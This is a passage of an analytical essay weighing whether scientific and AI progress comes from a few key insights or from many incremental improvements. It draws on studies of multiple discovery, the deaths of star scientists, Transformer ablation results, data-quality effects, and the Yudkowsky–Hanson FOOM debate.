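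An invention can also change the rate of progress without causing an immediate leap. In western Europe, the output of books doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and about every 43 years afterwards. The jump that followed the press was little larger than others in nearby centuries, but the faster growth mattered far more in the long run. At least 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The rarity of jumps is therefore weaker evidence against important ideas than it may seem, because a count of jumps can miss an idea whose main effect is to speed up later improvements.

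AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology trends in general. However, it followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten events come from three closely related measures of how fast people, messages and weapons could cross the Atlantic. The choice of measure also matters a great deal. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 had 0.7. Someone willing to lose money can build a ship five times too big, but it is much harder to make shipping five times cheaper. This supports Christiano's expectation that progress is smoother in whatever people in an industry most want to improve.

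### Discoveries that several people made

Even if one innovation was far more valuable than the rest, it may have owed little to its particular discoverer. Sociologists have tested this by looking for multiple discoveries, which two or more people made independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including calculus, which both Newton and Leibniz developed, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace proposed. They argued that such discoveries become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge and enough able people.

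In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery, in which researchers independently discover the same thing, was the normal pattern. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries in detail, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton thought that many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had others if rivals had not abandoned their work when they saw the result in print.

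In about a fifth of the cases in his sample, the independent discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart. A multiple discovery shows that the first discoverer was replaceable in the end, but in a fast-moving field a ten-year delay could matter a great deal.

The list also doesn't show what share of all discoveries had more than one discoverer. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's figures with a game of chance. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples will have no hand on them, 368 will have one, 184 will have two and 61 will have three. The last two figures are close to Merton's 179 and 51. If discovery works like this, we should expect multiples in about the numbers Merton found, even though most discoveries have only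 one discoverer.

Those lone discoverers are not indispensable in the game, however. If the only person to reach for an apple had not played, the apple would still have been on the tree when the others reached again, and the chance that at least one of them would take it is about 63%. As in economists' search models, the wait is short when many people are reaching, so a discovery made by one person in a crowded field may have come only slightly earlier than it would have without them.

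Compilers of these lists also have to decide when two discoveries are the same. If they describe discoveries broadly enough, as "the steam engine" or "evolution", almost every discovery has several discoverers. If they describe them more narrowly, Darwin's and Wallace's theories could count as separate discoveries, because they differ in important ways. The lists are good evidence that people often reach similar results independently, but the exact totals mean little.

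Merton still saw a role for genius. He suggested that a great scientist makes many discoveries that others would otherwise have made separately. His example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who acknowledged in his writings that other people had also made at least 32 of his discoveries. It took 30 other scientists, some of them famous themselves, to match those 32. On this account, Kelvin was replaceable, but only by a large group. Someone who holds the production view can readily accept this, since it means that an exceptional person supplies an unusual amount of research labour.

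Technology companies show a similar pattern. In *Timing Technology*, the independent writer Gwern argues that most successful startups had many failed predecessors with much the same idea. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab were describing something like smartphones in the 1980s, and the company General Magic pursued a similar vision with small touchscreen devices, but others made fortunes from the idea decades later. Gwern concludes that ideas alone are worth little to an individual, because so many people have them, and that success depends on trying at the right moment.

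One of Gwern's examples is less favourable to this conclusion. People had imagined virtual reality since the 1950s. Palmer Luckey founded the headset company Oculus, which Facebook bought in 2014 for more than $2 billion. He said that anyone could have built his device for about $500 in 2008, but that nobody was paying attention. The delay of several years therefore seems to have come from a shortage of people willing to try.

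A determined person can also speed up a large engineering project. Grace notes that the businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. After the 1858 cable failed, replacing it took eight more years, mostly because few people would support another attempt. Field kept raising money and forming companies. Grace thinks fast communication between the continents might have come years later without him. He contributed persistence and finance, which neither view of progress emphasises.

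### Discoveries that nobody else was near

Some discoveries may have had no competitors at all. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth started a collection of these on LessWrong with his 2024 question *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*. He thought that people who want their own research to make a difference should study such cases, since a discovery that someone else was about to make changes little. He offered four tentative examples:

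- **Information theory.** Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948. Wentworth knew of related work from 20 years earlier, but thought it contained none of the central ideas.
- **Special relativity.** Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics before Einstein, but Wentworth thought that nobody else understood what it meant.
- **Penicillin.** Someone had noticed that mould could kill bacteria about 30 years earlier, but nobody had investigated it as a medicine.
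- **The germ theory of disease.** Microscopes had existed for two centuries before Louis Pasteur combined observations, theory, experiments and practical uses.

Special relativity may not have depended on Einstein, who later wrote that it had been ripe for discovery in 1905. His general theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, is a better candidate for a breakthrough that needed him. The mathematician David Hilbert was close to its final equations in 1915, but he was building on ideas that Einstein had been developing since 1907.

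Shannon has a stronger claim to have been indispensable. Engineers of his time generally thought that different kinds of signal needed different equipment, but Shannon showed that one measure of capacity applies to every kind. The inventors of the transistor, who worked at the same company, worried that a university laboratory would beat them to it. There is no comparable sign that anyone was about to beat Shannon to his result, though a competitor who had only begun to think about the problem might have left no trace.

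A commenter on Wentworth's question pointed out that it is hard to confirm that a discovery had no competitors unless people ignored it for a long time. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity are the standard example. He published them in 1866, but hardly anyone used them until 1900, when several scientists rediscovered them independently. Mendel's own work may therefore have changed very little. A discovery can have almost no effect because it is decades ahead of its time.

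Mendel also had predecessors. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2021) describes one, Imre Festetics, who had already formulated rules of heredity. One rule was that grandparents' traits can reappear in later generations after skipping the parents. Festetics did not have Mendel's numerical ratios, but his case shows that a discovery can look solitary because people have forgotten the earlier work.

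The same commenter suggested that widely accepted discoveries, such as Shannon's and Einstein's, may have succeeded because their fields were ready for them. Competitors might have been close behind and had no chance to publish. Better evidence that a discoverer was indispensable would be a discovery that was lost and then recognised as a major advance as soon as it was found again. If someone had found a proof by Fermat of his Last Theorem in an attic in 1950, we would know that nobody else had found one despite centuries of work. It would also help if everyone in a small field said they had been nowhere near the result, although they might say so only to be polite, or not know what their own students were about to find.

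Even a short head start can matter if discoveries have to come in order. The commenter imagined a field with one important discovery a year, each depending on the one before. Someone who makes a discovery a year early also brings all the later ones forward by a year. Extending this example, suppose that particular people each brought one of 30 successive discoveries forward by two years. Without those people, the field would be 60 years behind. If the 30 discoveries did not depend on each other, it would be only two years behind. The importance of individuals therefore depends partly on how much of science is sequential, and lists of discoveries do not record this.

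### Do ordinary scientists matter?

Even if few individual scientists are irreplaceable, most progress could still come from a small group. The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset took the opposite view in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), writing that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre". He argued that modern science divides problems into pieces so small and routine that people of modest ability can make useful contributions.

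In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested José Ortega y Gasset's claim that science advances largely through the work of many ordinary researchers. They looked at whose work physicists cited. A small group of physicists received most of the citations, and even less prominent authors relied mainly on work by this elite. If Ortega was right, the citations should have been spread across a large number of ordinary researchers. The Coles suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

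In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Lutz Bornmann and colleagues (2010) reached a similar result across several fields: highly cited papers cited other highly cited papers more often than less-cited papers did. This fits the insight view's claim that value is concentrated, and it suggests that Ortega overstated the contribution of ordinary scientists.

References are an imperfect record of whose work a scientist used, though. Researchers tend to cite famous colleagues for ideas that many people helped to develop, an effect that Merton described in 1968. They seldom cite the person who maintained an instrument, taught them a technique or showed that a tempting approach did not work. Citation counts therefore probably understate what ordinary scientists contribute.

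The Coles' suggestion about cutting the number of scientists also assumes that someone can identify the unproductive ones in advance. If a university could pick out the best 10% of its future researchers while they were students, it might manage without the rest. If it couldn't, a smaller profession would also lose some of its future leaders.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

Sudden deaths offer a cleaner test than citations because they remove a scientist for reasons unrelated to the state of the research. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They came from an elite of about 10,000, roughly the top 5% of the profession, selected by measures such as funding, citations, patents and prizes. The paper compared the dead scientists' coauthors at US medical schools with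 similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had survived.

After an exceptional researcher died, their coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The fall was larger for coauthors who worked on closely related topics and for those whose lost colleague had been heavily cited. If the cause had been the loss of a powerful friend who could help with grants and journals, the coauthors of the best-connected scientists should have suffered most, but they did not. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas". This is some of the best evidence that exceptional researchers provide something their colleagues can't easily get elsewhere.

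In a larger study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed whole areas of research after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. They grouped papers by subject into more than 3,000 small fields in which these scientists had worked, and compared these with about 31,000 similar fields whose eminent scientists had not died. The number of papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by about 21%, while the number by everyone else rose by almost 9%.

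Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these fields, so the smaller percentage rise among other researchers outweighed the collaborators' decline. The total rose by about 5%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Other researchers therefore made up for the collaborators' lost papers, but not necessarily for those the stars would have written, because Azoulay and colleagues excluded the stars' own papers from the count.

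The new papers were often important. Outsiders produced about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by later citations, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter. Most of the additional authors had done little or no work in the field before. They worked on its main topics but drew on newer research from elsewhere, and they seldom overturned what the star had established.

Many of these outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive. Hardly any of the stars had the formal power to keep them out, since only three of the 452 had sat on federal grant review panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. But the increase was larger where the star had been especially accomplished, which suggests that outsiders were reluctant to compete with a dominant figure. An exceptional scientist can therefore help close colleagues while discouraging other people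 with good ideas. Across a field, able researchers were less scarce than the collaborators' losses suggested.

These studies measure output, so they can't show when someone would have made a particular discovery. After a death, outsiders bring different ideas into the field, and nobody can observe what the star would have found next. A field might publish just as many excellent papers and still miss one result for 20 years. The averages could also hide a rare but enormous loss. The stars in the larger study died at an average age of 61, when many had probably already done their best-known work, and few scientists in any top 5% are comparable to Shannon or Einstein. If one of the 452 had been about to make a discovery as important as theirs, the average number of papers would barely have changed.

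Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to other sciences. Most life scientists work in small, fairly separate fields, where a newcomer can set up a laboratory and start work. Pure mathematics has much smaller teams, and particle physics depends on a few huge machines, so the loss of a leader might have different effects in either field.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

The Nazi government created another natural experiment when it began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933. Some departments lost many of their best scientists, while others lost none. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared these losses with Allied bombing damage to university buildings during the Second World War to measure the importance of scientists and of physical capital in the same universities.

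In German universities at that time, scientists were harder to replace than buildings and equipment, and star scientists were the hardest to replace. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. The dismissal of star scientists caused much larger losses.

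This fits poorly with a version of the production view that treats capital and labour as easy to substitute for each other. But Waldinger cautioned in an article for the London School of Economics that research now relies much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. Lacking the right machine may stop a physicist's work today in a way that losing an office would not have stopped a mathematician's in 1935.

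Waldinger's earlier paper, *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), used the dismissals to test whether scientists become less productive when they lose good colleagues. It followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. Losing colleagues from their own department, even excellent ones, did not make the remaining scientists publish less. The departments therefore probably suffered mainly because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and the universities failed to hire equally good replacements. Azoulay and colleagues found larger effects because they looked at coauthors, who had shared ideas and projects with the lost scientist.

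Many of the scientists dismissed from German departments continued their work abroad, so a department's loss was not necessarily a loss to science. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines how the arrival of some of them affected American chemistry, comparing the émigrés' research fields with those of other German chemists. Patents by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from researchers who were new to these fields, while the inventors already working there did not become much more productive. The arrival of leading scientists therefore attracted newcomers in American chemistry, although in the life sciences newcomers often entered a field after a leading scientist died.

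## Has AI itself advanced through a few ideas or through many?

AI researchers can retrain a model without one of its components and see how much worse it performs, which lets them measure separate ideas in a common unit. Historians of other technologies can rarely do this, because they can't observe what would have happened without, for example, Pasteur. So far, the measurements suggest that a few changes were very valuable, and that most of the value appeared only as companies spent more on compute.

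### Measuring ideas in compute

The unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If an old method needs 10^20 arithmetic operations to reach some level and a new one needs 2.5×10^19, the gain is 4. Researchers usually measure performance by loss, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next piece of a text.

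Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to a whole field. They gathered test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known scaling law:

loss = a/N^u + b/D^v

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To account for better methods, the equation multiplies N and D by factors that each grow by a fixed percentage every year, as if the model had more parameters and text than it really had. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two factors combine into one for compute. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

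Between 2014 and 2023, this rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Compute use grew about a millionfold over the same period, so Ho and colleagues attributed more of the improvement to compute than to methods. They called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation and noted that their data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Budgets also grew as methods improved, which makes it hard for any statistical model to separate their effects.

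### Taking a Transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to list the improvements behind the reported 22,000-fold gain from better methods. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

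The largest gain from any single component was a factor of 1.87, which came from changing how the network rescales its numbers between layers. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67. A better way of representing word order gave 1.44, and a newer version of the formula inside each layer gave 1.17. The choice of schedule for slowing down learning over a training run made a difference of less than 5%.

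The changes also improved efficiency less in combination than their separate gains predict. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four components changed back to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard kind of recurrent network before 2017. Multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

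They explain the shortfall by comparison with a car. A modern car with the engine of a Ford Model T might run worse than the original Model T, because the old engine does not fit the parts around it. Someone who tested every part this way would give each too much credit. The same problem affects any attempt to show that small improvements matter by multiplying the gains from a long list of them.

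Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they could not easily test. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, might contribute a factor of 2, better training data a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into units a factor of about 1.6. These estimates bring the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Two changes whose value grew

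The small models had hidden part of the answer, because some methods become more valuable as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate for each family. They subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss fell as a power of compute, C:

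remaining loss = constant × C^(−s)

The exponent s was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer that uses compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so it multiplies by about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one.

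The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. The later refinements therefore seem to help by about the same factor at any scale. The move from LSTMs to Transformers, however, is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its gain changes with the amount of compute.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who named their model Chinchilla, found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. Kaplan's group erred partly because it studied small models.

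The mistake made little difference at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which switching to the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3×10^22 and roughly 18 at 10^24. The trend they use for notable models reaches 1.3×10^22 operations in 2023, though the largest models used far more. The formula assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, but for many models nobody knows whether they were.

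The table shows how the gains combine at the 2023 level. Because the gains multiply, the last column compares their logarithms. A 100-fold gain therefore counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
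| All the other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better text splitting or many uncounted small improvements might explain the gap.

Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with much less, a gain of 7.2, or about 20% of all progress in methods on the same logarithmic scale. But they assumed that the Transformer lowers loss by the same proportion at every scale, which leaves out the effect that Gundlach and colleagues found most important.

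### A very long extrapolation

The weakness of this result is that nobody has trained an LSTM with anything like the compute of a leading model. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the 2023 compute budget is about 100,000 times that of the largest LSTM runs. When the curves are extrapolated that far, a small error in the exponents produces a large error in the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, while keeping the curves fixed at a compute level they had tested, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two changes still made up most of the gain in every case.

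The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, used an earlier version to derive a gain of over 20,000 at 10^23 operations, and called the extrapolation heroic. The current curves imply well under half that gain.

The figure of 352 could be too high or too low. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might give LSTMs a steeper curve. But the experiments used passages of only 128 text units, and Transformers may have a larger advantage over recurrent networks on long passages. The experiments are good evidence that Transformers make better use of extra compute, but the figure itself is a rough guess.

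### A few ideas that needed a lot of money

These results favour the insight view's claim that progress is concentrated in a few ideas. Two changes outweigh everything else on the list, and one of them is the Transformer, the favourite example of that view's defenders. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend more on finding new architectures than on refining old ones.

But without the growth in spending, the same two changes would have helped far less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years. The same papers helped a company with a huge budget much more than a student with one graphics card.

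Rising budgets can even create the appearance of new ideas. Suppose developers had stopped inventing after adopting mixture-of-experts Transformers and had only trained larger ones each year. Their methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but would show a constant twofold gain over an ordinary Transformer. A smooth curve of algorithmic progress is therefore poor evidence for a steady stream of small inventions, though someone who holds the production view might read it that way.

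Spending also affected when people could make the discoveries. Steven Byrnes, who expects a new AI paradigm to replace language models, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the error Chinchilla corrected made little difference until training runs became huge, and that finding it took a series of expensive runs. If so, a brilliant researcher with a small budget in 2020 could hardly have noticed it. Scale dependence therefore matters for forecasts of automated research, since AI systems doing research might face the same obstacle without more compute.

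The 72% also does not measure how much the world would have lost if nobody had invented the Transformer. It comes from comparing the Transformer with a kind of LSTM available in 2012, as if everyone would otherwise have kept using that LSTM for another decade. Some other parallel designs of the time might have scaled well too. The table also counts the whole Transformer as one change.

Many of the small changes may matter more than their measured gains suggest, because they make it possible for developers to use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that some of the components they tested make training much more stable while saving few operations. Other advances, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, or techniques for dividing a model among many chips, save time without reducing the number of operations, so a measure based on operations misses their benefit. If training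 had kept failing at larger sizes, the Transformer would never have reached the scale at which it was hundreds of times as efficient as an LSTM.

### How much came from better data?

A rival explanation is that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Anson Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument he knows of for this view. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they process the text heavily and add a great deal of synthetic data, which other models write for the tasks developers care about. The labelling company Surge AI, which supplies human-made examples, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Ho and colleagues' 2024 method can't separate better data from better use of the same data.

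Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text. They then trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. They didn't compare the models by loss because the differences in training text would have made that unfair.

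At 10^19 operations, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The people who built the 2025 collection drew on far more of the web and trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

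Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. In terms of compute, however, multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of about 44, while measuring them together gave a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall with components.

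The experiment is fair evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small models, but it may exaggerate the value of data for large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large one can absorb almost anything. They also warn against dismissing model research, which may have contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. Most of the collections they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much further selection can help.

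Data work mostly fits the production view. Companies pay large numbers of experts to write examples, and engineers try one filter after another. But some of the gain comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and compute figures for distilled models can be misleading. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute already spent on the larger model.

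### Amodei's multipliers and Byrnes's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes progress quite differently from Gundlach and colleagues. In a 2025 essay quoted by Byrnes, he wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers". He put many at around 1.2, some at around 2, and an occasional one at around 10. He guessed that together they improved efficiency about fourfold a year.

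This resembles the production view, but whether it supports that view depends on how many small gains there are for each large one, which Amodei did not say. It takes nearly 13 separate 1.2-fold gains, multiplied together, to equal one tenfold gain. If a laboratory finds 50 small gains for each large one, the small ones contribute more in total, but if it finds only five, the large one contributes more. Gains that overlap, as they did in the experiments, would also have a smaller combined effect than their individual sizes imply.

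Byrnes doubts the total. Even allowing for slower progress in earlier years, he thinks Amodei's claim implies a gain of at least 3,000 over the seven years or so that Amodei had been working on Transformers. Byrnes sorts the advances in language models into five kinds and finds no room for so much:

- Changes to the core learning method, such as architecture and optimisers. Apart from the Transformer itself, he thinks these have probably brought a gain of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.
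- Methods that let a model work with much longer texts. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
- Engineering that fits the training to particular chips. This could bring a factor of 20 over a careless first attempt, but it has a ceiling, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data, including distillation.
- Changes that give a model new abilities instead of making it cheaper, such as learning from human feedback or reasoning at length.

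He suspects that Amodei counts some of the engineering twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them reduces this to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. Someone might call that a multiplier of 1.5, but anyone who counted the new chips at full value has already included it. Similarly, if a new chip can do faster, less precise arithmetic and engineers make the training work with it, the gain may appear under both hardware and algorithms.

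As a rough check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small language model built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training it cost $73, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train GPT-2, which performs about as well. Byrnes breaks this 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. He chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they do not confirm the account.

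Amodei has seen the internal results of leading laboratories, and Byrnes writes that he has never trained a language model. But the objection about double counting does not depend on inside knowledge, and Amodei does not explain in his description how he separated hardware from methods. Small multipliers could also be common and valuable without combining to a fourfold improvement each year.

Byrnes's account also changes the usual sides of the debate. He associates Christiano with the idea that people quickly approach the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Others expect a method to keep improving by many orders of magnitude through thousands of years of combined work. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first idea, and he uses it to argue for a sudden takeoff. If a new paradigm needed little refinement after its central insight, its inventors could soon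 reach most of its potential. He adds that an analogy with language models is not very strong evidence either way.

### How fast are methods improving now?

Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 was that better methods and data together cut the training compute needed for a given ability about tenfold each year. He gave an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Other estimates he collected have central values from 3 to about 20, also with wide ranges. Parker Whitfill has argued that the 2024 method could overstate the growth rate by up to nine times, partly because it treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time.

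Simple comparisons between models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

Even a tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to explain by known inventions. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient. Ho does not think their designs differ nearly enough to explain that. He believes better data and scale dependence both play a large part, but he is not sure that even together they account for the full gain. He also thinks better data more easily explains why AI kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

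The largest gap in this evidence is post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, including the trial-and-reward learning behind reasoning models. Companies publish little about the compute they use for it, so nobody can measure a reliable trend. One early estimate put the gain from reasoning at about 10 on some science and mathematics tests, though such models also cost more to run. Patel and Han say that much of the progress of the last two years came from post-training. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out, so the figure of 88% describes only the initial stage of training, and only up to 2023, well before the much faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

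Reasoning could turn out to be a third large idea, or it could consist mainly of many improvements to training tasks and software. No study has yet taken post-training methods apart one by one, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

### Two readings of AlphaGo

The older forecasts can also be tested, and the most disputed case is the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still by learning only from games against itself. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and other games.

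Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as support for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he argued that the program used none of the knowledge about Go that humans had built up over centuries, and played better as a result. He added that Hanson had expected AI projects to depend on components from many companies, but one laboratory had pulled ahead with a fairly simple system. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, even without improving their own code. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted this either, and had lost money betting against it.

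His account of DeepMind's lead also gives the other side some support. He suggested that rivals could not copy AlphaGo Zero because Google had special chips, or because DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas, or both, and neither explanation requires a secret insight. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for rapid progress in narrow tools, and that one simple system for one game is weak evidence of how complex a general intelligence must be.

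In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said that Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a traditional unit of playing strength, per year from 1980 to 2015. He put the first version of AlphaGo four or five stones above the best programs of four years earlier, which roughly fit that trend. Yudkowsky objected that stones might hide the size of the jump, and preferred Elo ratings, which depend on how often one player beats another.

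Christiano recalculated in Elo for the later self-taught system, which was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. Earlier progress had been about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted some years for better hardware and inflated ratings, but still settled on about ten years, twice his first estimate. That is close to the threshold at which AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity.

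Christiano therefore accepted a large jump, but he did not think it contradicted his view. Very few people had worked seriously on Go, and DeepMind put far more engineering into it than anyone had before. Chess, which had attracted much more effort, had a smaller jump when neural networks arrived. His explanation is plausible, though it would be more convincing if he had named Go in advance as a field where a jump was likely.

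Go turned out to be a special case in AI, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules always determine who won. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started from human games, and reasoning models learn by trial and reward only after training on a great deal of human text.

### Who won the 2008 debate?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* offers a more systematic test. It takes predictions from the collected debate that later events could check, and compares how surprised each man's followers would have been by what happened. By this measure, Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, the hand-built database, and on whether AI would arrive before uploaded human brains. Hanson did better on whether AI projects would be able to share knowledge and improvements, and on the importance of compute. Overall, it rates Hanson slightly higher.

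The author's main example on compute was AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. In the author's view, its most important feature was that its creators wrote it to run on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. The basic method was old, which fits Hanson's claim about cheaper hardware.

Readers disputed several of the scores. One thought Yudkowsky had been right that AIs would not easily exchange what they had learned, because developers still train most new models from scratch. Others answered that researchers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their parameters, although this generally works only if the networks share an early stage of training. Another reader argued that Hanson's view should have ruled out deep learning, since he expected intelligence to need much separate engineering for different skills. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy"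 to expect to reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky has said that he came off better than Hanson.

The score also depends on how one reads vague statements. Yudkowsky later said he had argued in the debate that simple designs would handle many different tasks, which would count strongly in his favour. The author searched the text and found no clear prediction of this kind. A later reviewer of the post compared the exercise to astrology, in which people write things that others will later read as correct predictions. The narrow margin between the two men therefore means little. The result on compute is more reliable, because Yudkowsky's guess about desktop computers was specific.

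One reader challenged even that result by imagining sending modern chips or modern research back to 2008. With the chips, people might have invented the Transformer, but with only the Transformer paper and later research, the reader thought, they would have made rapid progress on the hardware they had. Gundlach and colleagues' curves suggest that either would have been much less useful without the other. In a training run small enough for a 2008 desktop, a Transformer would have been perhaps 10 or 20 times as efficient as an LSTM. An LSTM trained with 1.3×10^22 operations, the level they used for 2023, would have done only about as well as a Transformer trained with less than 1% of that compute.

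## How much would automating engineering speed up AI research?

Even if a few ideas account for most of the gains in AI, engineers may still do most of the daily work. In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt and Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong member, argued about what would happen if AI took over that work, in comments on the forum post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* The post describes a slow and a fast path to AGI. On the slow path, AI tools only double the speed of the people looking for new ideas.

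### Insights or engineering?

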